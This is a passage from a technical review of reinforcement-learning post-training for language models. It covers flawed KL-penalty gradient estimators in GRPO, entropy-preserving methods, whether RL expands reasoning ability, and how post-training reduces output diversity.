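Developers who intend to use the reverse KL may be training with a different penalty, as Shah and colleagues' comparison of estimators showed. Tang and Munos (2025) explain why in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The KL divergence is an average over responses sampled from the policy, so changing the policy's weights changes both the log-ratio for each response and how often each response occurs. Differentiating an estimate computed from a fixed batch of samples captures only the change in the log-ratios.

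The simplest estimate is log [π(y)/ref(y)] for a sampled response. The reference model is fixed, so the gradient with respect to the policy's weights is ∇log π(y), and its average over the policy's samples is

Σ π(y)·∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to one. A developer who puts this estimate in the loss gets no penalty on average, only extra noise, however large β is.

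GRPO's usual estimate adds a correction to reduce the noise:

log [π(y)/ref(y)] + ref(y)/π(y) − 1

The correction averages to zero, so the estimate of the divergence is still right. But the correction's gradient averages to −Σ ref(y)·∇log π(y), which is the gradient of the *forward* KL. (Tang and Munos use the word "reverse" for the divergence that GX-Chen and colleagues call forward.) Tang and Munos call this effect "incidental". Multiplying the correction by any number leaves the estimate unbiased but changes the strength of the penalty by the same factor. A third estimate, half the square of the log-ratio, is biased but has the right gradient for the reverse KL.

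Most implementations compute the penalty token by token, which ignores how an early token affects the divergence at later positions. With GRPO's estimate, the penalty becomes a forward KL at each token, averaged over responses sampled from the policy. Tang and Munos point out that its gradient doesn't match that of any standard divergence between whole responses. So the debate about replacing the reverse KL in GRPO is often about a penalty that GRPO, as usually implemented, doesn't apply.

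The practical effect depends on how far the policy moves from the reference model. In simulations with 100 possible responses, training with GRPO's estimate converged to the forward KL optimum instead of the intended reverse KL optimum. Tang and Munos also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems at β = 0.001, and found nearly the same trade-off between reward and divergence for GRPO's estimate and the correct gradient. This is probably because the two divergences are close when the policy stays near the reference model. But when they trained the same model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, the correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while GRPO's estimate made little progress.

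Shah and colleagues found larger differences in ordinary training on mathematics. When they put the plain log-ratio in the loss, runs with a Llama model became unstable at three of the four values of β they tried. When they put GRPO's estimate in the reward, accuracy collapsed partly or completely at every value, for both Llama and Qwen. The other two combinations trained reliably. With Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.05, the plain log-ratio in the reward, which has the correct gradient, beat GRPO's estimate in the loss by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. With Llama the gains were 16% and 4%. These scores are average accuracies, so they don't measure diversity.

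### What happens in training runs

The target is where training would end if optimization were perfect, but in practice a weak penalty pushes the policy toward it only weakly. In the running example, a policy that always answers A is 0.25 nats farther from the reference model than the target is. At β = 0.04, that lowers the objective by 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. At β = 0.001, the reduction is only 0.00025, which the noise from sampling a few responses can easily hide.

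GX-Chen and colleagues' simplest experiment with a language model fits this explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 in a fixed format and rewarded both equally. With β between 0.001 and 0.03, all runs but one ended up producing a single number. Most of these settled on 1, which the base model prefers, implying that some settled on 2. The objective cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, because its optimum keeps the base model's preference for 1. So at least part of the collapse came from the training process, as it does without a penalty, rather than from the "design" in the paper's title.

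In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared training with no KL term, with a reverse KL penalty and with a forward KL penalty. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL database queries. The Bird benchmark matches the training data, while Spider is a different set of SQL tasks. The last column shows average pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64. All figures are percentages.

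| Training | Bird, one greedy answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO without KL | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

On the task it was trained for, the model with the reverse KL penalty kept more of its range than the one without a penalty, but still lost some. The penalty made no difference on Spider and made things worse on mathematics. Li, Zhou and colleagues also took the problems the original model could solve within eight tries and checked how many the trained models still solved. Models trained without a KL term and models trained with reverse KL both still solved only about 85% of them. The reverse KL model did better than that on Bird but fell to about GRPO's level on Spider.

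GRPO without any KL term lost more diversity than training with the reverse KL on Bird and just as much on Spider, so these results don't support the paper's claim that the reverse KL is a "primary cause" of the loss. When Li, Zhou and colleagues trained on mathematics, adding the reverse KL to GRPO lowered average pass@k by two points for Llama and raised it by 0.3 for a Qwen model. The penalty's effect outside the training task seems to depend on the model and the task, and most of the evidence comes from a single coefficient, 0.01. With coefficients above 0.02, the reverse KL model learned the SQL task less well than a model with no penalty.

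The direction of the divergence may explain little of the good results in the forward KL row. Li, Zhou and colleagues apply the forward KL term only to prompts the original model answered correctly in at least six of eight tries, and they compute it from correct responses collected before training. They use no penalty on harder prompts. Minimizing the forward KL on stored responses amounts to raising their log-probability, which is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The comparison therefore changes the divergence, the choice of prompts and the kind of training at once.

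In another test, they used a related symmetric divergence and applied both the rehearsal term and the reward to the whole dataset. Pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the original model's 75.0%, but greedy accuracy dropped to 57.4%, below that of GRPO without KL.

The method in *Beyond Mode Collapse* has a similar confound. It gives each response in a group a target share proportional to exp(R/α) and penalizes the squared difference between that share and the policy's. Equally rewarded responses get equal target shares, regardless of their probability under the reference model. On a set of hard optimization puzzles, the method scored 43.9% on solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. The more even target could explain that gain, so the result doesn't show that a forward KL penalty toward the reference model would work as well.

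### Changing the reward to even out the target

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy also changes the target, but it keeps the KL penalty. They call it *Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation* (MARA). The algorithm first picks out the responses in a batch whose reward reaches a threshold. Among these it takes the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Each response y above the threshold then receives a new reward,

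R̄(y) = R(z) + β·[log ref(z) − log ref(y)],

and responses below the threshold keep their old one. The added term exactly offsets the reference model's preference, so in the formula for the log-ratio everything cancels and all good responses become equally likely under the target. In the running example, A is the anchor and keeps a reward of 1. At β = 0.04, B's reward rises to 1.05, and the target becomes 50% A and 50% B.

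In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs with MARA produced both numbers about equally often and still learned the format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and counted the distinct kinds of answer it gave to open-ended prompts. The average was 4.01 before training and 3.88 after training with RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO. With MARA it was 4.14 under a reverse KL penalty and 4.62 under a forward one. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward KL result is clearly distinguishable from noise. Scores from a second reward model, not used in training, also rose from 1.28 with RLOO to 1.45 and 1.60 with MARA. By one measure, the answers differed less in meaning after training than before it under every method.

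In simulated drug design, MARA also found a somewhat larger number of distinct high-scoring molecules than a standard algorithm (6,834 against 6,569 in one task). In three of the four comparisons, the gain was at least about as large as the variation between runs. MARA's molecules were about as varied in structure as the standard algorithm's.

Unlike inverse probability scaling, MARA doesn't need a way to decide which responses count as the same outcome. But it equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, so a solution that can be worded in a thousand ways gets a thousand times the target probability of a solution with only one wording. It also cancels the pull toward the reference model for every response above the threshold. If a strange text earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, the MARA target makes it as likely as a fluent, ordinary answer, whereas the original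 KL penalty would have made it less likely.

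## Do entropy bonuses restore exploration?

An entropy bonus can stop entropy from collapsing, but much of the randomness it adds goes to tokens that don't help solve the problem. Methods that preserve variety only at selected tokens have worked better, and some have raised accuracy on mathematics by several points. Whether reinforcement learning can lead a model to solutions it could not have produced before training is a separate and less settled question.

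### How a language model explores

A language model explores only by sampling. Training can reinforce a good solution only after the model writes it, so it can't reinforce one that the model has stopped writing.

Low entropy does the most harm on questions where the model's most likely answer is wrong. In the running example, the model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If the right answer to one question is C, a group of eight responses has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of including it at least once. If training on other questions sharpens the probabilities to 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, that chance falls to 8%. In the other 92% of groups, every response is wrong, so the model learns nothing from the rewards.

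### Why a uniform bonus often fails

The usual bonus adds α·H to the objective at every token, where H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Cui and colleagues tried four values of α. At 0.0001 and 0.001, the bonus barely affected entropy, and at 0.01 it caused an *entropy explosion*, in which the probabilities spread out uncontrollably. At 0.005, entropy stayed level, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. A KL penalty toward the reference model also kept entropy level, but it made accuracy worse.

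*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of entropy bonuses to the size of the vocabulary and the length of the responses. At each step a model chooses among about 150,000 tokens, only a few of which make sense. The entropy formula treats sensible and useless tokens alike, and entropy is highest when probability is spread evenly over all of them. Suppose a model is certain of the next token, and training then shifts 1% of the probability to other tokens. Shifting it to one plausible alternative raises entropy by 0.056 nats, while spreading it evenly over the whole vocabulary raises entropy by 0.175 nats, about three times as much.

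An entropy bonus that does little harm in short answers will probably hurt long ones. If the model picks a useless token with probability ε at each step, and one such token is enough to ruin the reasoning, then the reasoning in a response of T tokens stays intact with probability (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 0.1%, that probability is 97% at 32 tokens, about 13.5% at 2,000 tokens, and less than one in 3,000 at 8,192 tokens. The assumption that one bad token ruins the reasoning is harsh, since a model can sometimes notice a slip and correct it.

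Huang and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by varying the maximum response length. On competition mathematics, a bonus strength α of 0.0001 or 0.001 improved accuracy when the limit was 512 tokens, but every strength they tried lowered accuracy at limits of 4,096 or more. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, α = 0.01 lowered the score by 30 points at a limit of 32 tokens. At 512 tokens, it lowered the score by 64.1 points, nearly the model's entire score without a bonus.

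### Adding entropy only where it can help

*TRE* addresses this with *trust-region entropy*, which is computed over plausible tokens only. The algorithm keeps either the two most likely tokens or the smallest set that holds 99% of the probability. It rescales their probabilities to sum to one and rewards the entropy of the result, so the bonus does not reward moving probability to the rest of the vocabulary. In the 99% version, the bonus is zero wherever a single token holds at least 99% of the probability. Huang and colleagues report higher scores on mathematics, Countdown and a test of helpful and harmless replies than with plain PPO or the ordinary entropy bonus.

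Trust-region entropy limits which tokens gain probability, but it still applies throughout the response. Many tokens in a long solution are formatting or connecting words, and randomness there doesn't lead to a different solution. *PAEC* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore concentrates the bonus on likely decision points. It scores each position by its entropy among plausible tokens and by how close the top two candidates are in probability, then weights the bonus by that score. It also adds a penalty when the weighted entropy drops below a set fraction of its value early in training.

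They tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and five mathematics benchmarks. With a majority vote over several answers to each problem, the model averaged 41.6%, compared with 35.5% for GRPO and 38.7% for the best rival method. Single responses averaged 32.7%, barely above the rival's 32.4%. Three of the benchmarks are AIME sets with 30 problems each, so one AIME problem changes the majority-vote average by 0.67 points, and the 2.9-point lead over the rival equals about four problems. The majority-vote average fell to 38.8% without the penalty, and to 38.3% with the penalty but no weighting by position.

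### Changing the updates instead of adding a bonus

Other methods leave out the bonus and change how the optimizer treats certain tokens. The simplest, *clip-higher* from the GRPO variant DAPO, raises the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, which loosens the restraint on increasing the probability of rare tokens.

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov use the link between entropy loss and covariance. Both methods give each token the score

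c = (log p − average log p) × (A − average A),

where A is the token's advantage and the averages run over all tokens in the batch. A high score marks a token whose update would lower entropy. Clip-Cov draws tokens at random from those with scores between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov takes the highest-scoring tokens (0.2% of the batch for a 7-billion-parameter model, 0.02% for a 32-billion one) and penalizes any move away from the policy that generated them. This penalty doesn't involve the reference model.

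When entropy is low, the formula mostly picks out unlikely tokens in wrong responses, rather than confident choices that training is reinforcing. Its first factor, a token's log-probability minus the average, can't exceed the entropy, because a log-probability can't exceed zero and its average is minus the entropy. Suppose entropy is 0.3 and the average advantage is zero. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight is 2.65, so a token in a right response scores at most 0.8, below Clip-Cov's threshold of 1. A token with a probability of 1% in a wrong response with advantage −1 scores (−4.6 + 0.3) × (−1) = 4.3, so Clip-Cov can keep training from making it even less likely. Clip-higher also helps rare tokens, by letting their probabilities rise more when they appear in right responses.

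Cui and colleagues compared the three methods with GRPO on Qwen2.5 models and seven mathematics benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

| Method | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

After entropy leveled off under GRPO, it was more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. KL-Cov was also more accurate than GRPO, by 2.0 points on the smaller model and 6.4 on the larger. Two thirds of the larger gain came from AIME 2024 and 2025, the hardest benchmarks, which have only 60 problems in total. Clip-higher helped early in training, then became unstable and lost accuracy. The gains suggest that more exploration during training produced a better policy, but the benchmarks score single answers,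 so they don't measure how varied the final model's answers are.

### A search agent that collapsed and then exploded

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives a full history of the search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The agent is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers factual questions by searching Wikipedia, often several times per question. As entropy fell, the agent kept making the same queries and first guesses. The responses in a group earned similar rewards, and learning stalled. Training did not crash, and the reward could still look flat but healthy.

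Verma first tried an entropy bonus. With a large coefficient, entropy exploded and the agent wrote incoherent noise. A smaller coefficient also failed, but the book is inconsistent about how. One summary lists a return of the collapse, and another lists a slower explosion after a temporary peak in accuracy. According to Verma, the pressure toward collapse changes during training while the bonus stays fixed, so a coefficient that balances it at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400. Jin and colleagues used a bonus that switches on only when entropy drops below its starting value, which addresses part of this problem.

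Clip-higher only delayed the collapse. When Verma added Clip-Cov to it, entropy swung by smaller and smaller amounts, then drifted from 0.73 to about 0.64 by step 750, which is still more than three times the 0.188 at which the first run began.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The best version scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, but on only about 36 questions. Two later tests with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%. According to Verma's summary, this version also combined Clip-Cov with a new reward, so the run can't show how much Clip-Cov contributed to accuracy.

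Keeping entropy up doesn't help much if the model almost never samples a correct solution. In a later project, Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. In the first run, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and outputs shrank to about four tokens. After five rounds of changes, including a stronger Clip-Cov setting, the run stayed stable for 146 steps with steady entropy, but the model still did not improve. Verma concludes that the tasks were too hard for it.

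### Does training only make existing solutions more likely?

If reinforcement learning needs a correct sample to start from, it may be limited to what the base model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k at large k. If the base model solves as many problems as the trained model when both get hundreds of tries, training has mainly made existing solutions easier to sample.

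In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Sampling 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one at large k. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128, so staying near the base model did not preserve its range of solutions. Cui and colleagues accept that performance reaches a ceiling when entropy runs out, but they attribute this to the loss of entropy rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

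Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same crossover with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model, its GRPO-trained version and 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid of the two models. Where the models' most likely tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, the hybrid used the trained model's choice. Everywhere else it sampled from the base model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

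| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained with GRPO | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The hybrid kept about 90% of the gain in pass@1, and its pass@256 was 6.1 points higher than the trained model's (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0). Its lead over the base model was about as large, but the interval just included zero. So a model can have most of the accuracy that reinforcement learning adds without losing as much variety. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature from the usual 0.6 to 0.8 lowered its pass@256 instead.

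These results also count against the idea that training only sharpens. Sharpening the probabilities at one position never changes which token is most likely, yet most of the gain came from positions where the two models' top tokens differed. Zhang and colleagues tested sharpening directly by sampling from the base model in a way that favors its most probable responses. This recovered 18% of the gain on MATH-500, an easier benchmark, but did not consistently recover any on AIME. The AIME test is imperfect because the sampling method also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%.

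Neither study can show exactly which problems a base model is able to solve. A model that is right once in 1,000 tries has only a 23% chance of getting a right answer in 256 tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would succeed equally often. Varied final answers therefore raise large-k scores somewhat, whether or not the reasoning is sound. In 16 tries per problem, the base model gave 9.4 different final answers on average and the trained model gave 8.0.

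### Longer training and easier steps

Liu, Diao and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that reinforcement learning can expand what a model can solve if training runs long enough. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the policy has moved so far from the fixed reference model that the KL penalty dominates the objective. ProRL keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 also used periodic resets, while DAPO and another successful system dropped the penalty.

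Resetting the reference model loosens the KL penalty over time but adds no solutions of its own. A stage of training that reaches its optimum multiplies the probability of each response by exp(R/β) before rescaling, where R is the reward and β is the penalty coefficient. A second stage that starts from the new reference model multiplies it by exp(R/β) again, for a total of exp(2R/β), the same as a single stage with half the coefficient. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves the extreme case, that if the reference model has no chance of success on a problem, neither does the optimal policy.

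In practice a language model gives every response some probability, but it may never sample the right one. Longer training can overcome this because the model uses the same weights for all problems, so training on problems it sometimes solves can raise its chances on those it has never solved.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) supports this account with controlled experiments. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. This would explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, while several studies that found new abilities used synthetic tasks that pretraining hardly covers.

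Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to help models solve problems they previously couldn't. They trained five models and tested them on two AIME sets and MATH-500. Plain RLVR lowered pass@256 by only 0.5 points on average, but individual results varied widely. Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7% on AIME 2025, while a Llama model fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on MATH-500.

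Their own method runs in three rounds. Each round selects problems that the model solves rarely or never in 256 tries, fine-tunes the model on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applies GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had failed to solve in 256 tries. But fine-tuning on worked solutions is supervised training, and those solutions may have supplied the methods that GRPO then made more reliable. The gain is evidence that a model can exceed its earlier limits with a little outside help, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone would have produced the same improvement.

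## How much variety is lost in open-ended writing and advice?

Post-training (all training after pretraining) can remove more than half of the variety in a model's stories and in its answers to contested questions. In Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish a checkpoint from every stage, most of that loss happened in supervised training, before reinforcement learning began. RLHF can reduce variety further, and in an early experiment a stronger KL penalty reduced it even more.

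### Measuring variety when no two answers match

Researchers can count how often samples give the same answer to a mathematics problem. Two stories are almost never identical, so for open-ended tasks researchers measure how similar the texts are. Measures of wording count the distinct words and short phrases in a set of responses. Measures of meaning use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The *cosine similarity* of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated texts. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. Logical measures use a classifier that detects whether one text contradicts or implies another.

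Measurements of variety also depend on which texts are compared. Comparing many responses to one prompt shows whether a model repeats itself, while comparing one response to each of many prompts shows whether it writes in the same style regardless of the prompt. Responses from several models to one prompt show whether a user can get more variety by switching models.

After post-training, a model's stories can become more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared stories from the Olmo 3 base model and its finished reasoning model. The score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

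An average similarity also doesn't show how the ideas are distributed. Suppose two responses have a similarity of 0.9 if they share an idea and 0.7 if they don't. A model that splits its answers evenly between two ideas averages 0.8, because half of the pairs match. A model that uses one idea 71% of the time and otherwise a new one each time also averages about 0.8.

### Supervised tuning compared with RLHF

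Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it further with PPO against a reward model built from about 64,000 human comparisons. During PPO, they applied a KL penalty relative to the supervised model, with a coefficient of β = 0.05. They then sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from both the supervised and PPO models at temperature 1.

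The RLHF model's summaries of a single post varied much less in wording and meaning than the supervised model's, though the logical measure showed no meaningful difference. The drop in variety across different posts was small. RLHF also improved quality. GPT-4, as judge, chose the RLHF model's summaries over human-written ones more often than it chose the supervised model's.

Since the RLHF model started from the supervised one, the RLHF stage must have caused the drop in variety, but that stage combines a reward model, an optimizer and a KL penalty. To isolate the reward model's effect, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each post from the supervised model and kept the one with the highest reward. Across posts, the selected summaries were about as varied as ordinary supervised ones, or more so. Choosing by reward alone doesn't produce the more uniform style.

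Kirk and colleagues also trained models with β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. Larger values lowered the diversity of summaries of the same post and generally made the summaries worse. According to the formula for the optimal policy, larger values should have raised diversity, because the reference model was more varied than the trained policy. Training must therefore not have reached the optimum. One possible reason is that the algorithm estimates the penalty from single samples, which adds a lot of noise to the updates when β is high. Kirk and colleagues don't offer an explanation, and they trained no model without a penalty, so their results can't show whether a weak penalty is better than none.

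Kirk and colleagues found a meaningful difference in diversity between supervised and RLHF models only on summaries. They found none on general instructions, possibly because their measures were designed for short texts.

### Repetition within and between released models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured repetition in models' answers to real requests from chatbot users. They collected about 26,000 open-ended queries and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, with detailed results for 25 models. Each model answered each query 50 times at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a query was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of models. Two Qwen models gave the same nine-word answer when asked for a motto for a social media page about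 success and wealth.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that these numbers need a better point of comparison. Randomly paired answers to different queries have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same query will be more similar than that. From the original responses, they picked out pairs that answered the same query with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Among all the original same-query pairs, which were generated with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% exceeded 0.8. Sharing a topic therefore explains part of the reported repetition, but not all of it.

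Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the best-known example from the study by Jiang and colleagues, which described the answers to a request for a metaphor about time as two visible clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label answers from 43 of the original models, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. The rest used a variety of rare metaphors. In 15 newer models, 81% of answers mentioned a river, and the average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805 across 12 topics, so the newer models were about as repetitive as the original ones.

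People also compare time to a river, so the concentration could reflect ordinary human writing. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from people and 23 models across 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 among one model's answers and 0.657 among different people's answers to the same prompts. Comparing different models with each other is a fairer match for comparing different people, and most pairs of models were still more alike than pairs of people. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more similar than those of different models.

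These studies show that current models repeat themselves more than people do, but the repetition can't be traced to one term in a training objective. This is because the models differ in pretraining data, supervised examples, preference data, reward models, algorithms and penalties, and developers often don't publish these details. Jiang and colleagues leave the causes to future work.

Another of their findings does suggest a mechanism. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses and compared the average ratings with reward model scores. The scores tracked human ratings less well among responses that people considered about equally good. When the KL penalty is weak, a spurious difference in reward between two such responses can determine which one the policy produces.

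### Do annotators prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the narrowing to the preference data itself. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If annotators share this *typicality bias*, even a perfect reward model will learn it. The paper models the reward as

R(y) = quality(y) + α·log ref(y),

where ref(y) is the base model's probability of the response, a stand-in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives

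G(y) ∝ ref(y)^γ · exp(quality(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive bias makes γ larger than 1, so the more typical of two equally good responses becomes more likely. In the running example, if A and B are equally good and α equals β, γ is 2 and their probabilities change from 78% and 22% to 92% and 8%.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rate responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, annotators tended to rate the more typical response as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model used to measure typicality and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

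This is good evidence that ratings favor typical text, but weaker evidence that the bias causes mode collapse. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or detail, so some of the measured preference may be for better writing. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the test used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token is only 0.0057 on the total. If the rewards are on the same scale, γ is then about 1.1 at β = 0.05 and 6.7 at β = 0.001, so the same bias could have a mild or severe effect. The formula also predicts that a stronger KL penalty preserves more variety, contrary to the sweep by Kirk and colleagues. A direct test would train two models that differ only in whether the preference data contains the bias.

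### Asking for several answers at once

The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke several times. The idea is that even a model that has collapsed onto its most typical joke will produce a varied list, because a typical list of jokes is varied. The table gives semantic diversity in percent, averaged over several models, with human ratings of diversity from 1 to 4 in brackets.

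| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 (1.90) | 18.3 (2.07) | 21.9 (2.39) |
| Stories | 22.2 (2.74) | 29.6 (2.76) | 34.7 (3.06) |
| Jokes | 30.0 (1.83) | 58.8 (2.93) | 62.5 (3.01) |

Asking for a list accounts for most of the gain on every task by the automatic measure. The human raters agreed about jokes, but for poems and stories they saw a larger improvement when the request also asked for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, its coverage was 93% when asked only for all answers and 87% when also asked for probabilities.

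The remedy's success shows that post-trained models can still produce many of the alternatives they rarely offer. It doesn't confirm that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because the remedy works either way. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates that the method recovers about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Rewording a request has a smaller effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unusual metaphors, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

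### Which stage of training removes the variety?

Karouzos and colleagues followed three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through training. The Think version learns to reason before answering, and its supervised data comes from only two teacher models. The Instruct version continues from Think's supervised checkpoint with data from more sources. Both then go through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and then RLVR with no KL penalty. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table shows the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

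| Version | Supervised tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

On story prompts, 16 samples from the base model had the variety of about 6.9 completely different stories, compared with 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. A language model judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. On a dataset of conversations about contested values, Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity. Think's answers still often contradicted one another, while Instruct's mostly did not, so someone who asks Instruct for advice several times is less likely to hear opposing views.

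RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety when writing stories, but its stories were no better than the base model's. Its training did not reward good stories, so the result shows only that reinforcement learning on other tasks can leave a model's fiction largely unchanged. Training against a reward model for fiction could still reduce its variety.

The stage that reduces variety most differs between models. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step, as the older OLMo-2 models wrote stories. Supervised tuning reduced it by 42% and DPO by 21% in the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 15% and 26% in the 13-billion-parameter model. In a separate comparison of algorithms, supervised tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, after which DPO brought it to 2.17 and PPO to 2.19. PPO samples from the policy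 during training and DPO doesn't, so sampling probably doesn't cause this extra narrowing. Both methods learn from preferences and keep the policy close to a reference model, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the preference data from that of the regularizer.

Supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that outputs can be less or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning can bring their variety closer to that of the data in both cases.

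### Rewarding variety together with quality

A developer can also reward variety directly, but the effect depends on whether the variety score is added to the quality score or multiplied by it. Suppose seven of eight sampled stories share a plot and score 0.8 for quality, while the eighth is gibberish and scores 0. Each story's variety score is the share of the other seven that differ from it, which is 1/7 for the ordinary stories and 1 for the gibberish. Adding the two scores gives 0.94 for an ordinary story and 1.0 for the gibberish, so training would favor gibberish. Multiplying them gives 0.11 for an ordinary story and 0 for the gibberish. If the eighth were instead a story with a new plot and a quality score of 0.8, multiplying would give it 0.8.

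The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three preference-training methods that favor unusual responses. DivPO selects responses that are both good and rare, another method gives unusual responses more weight in the objective, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness.

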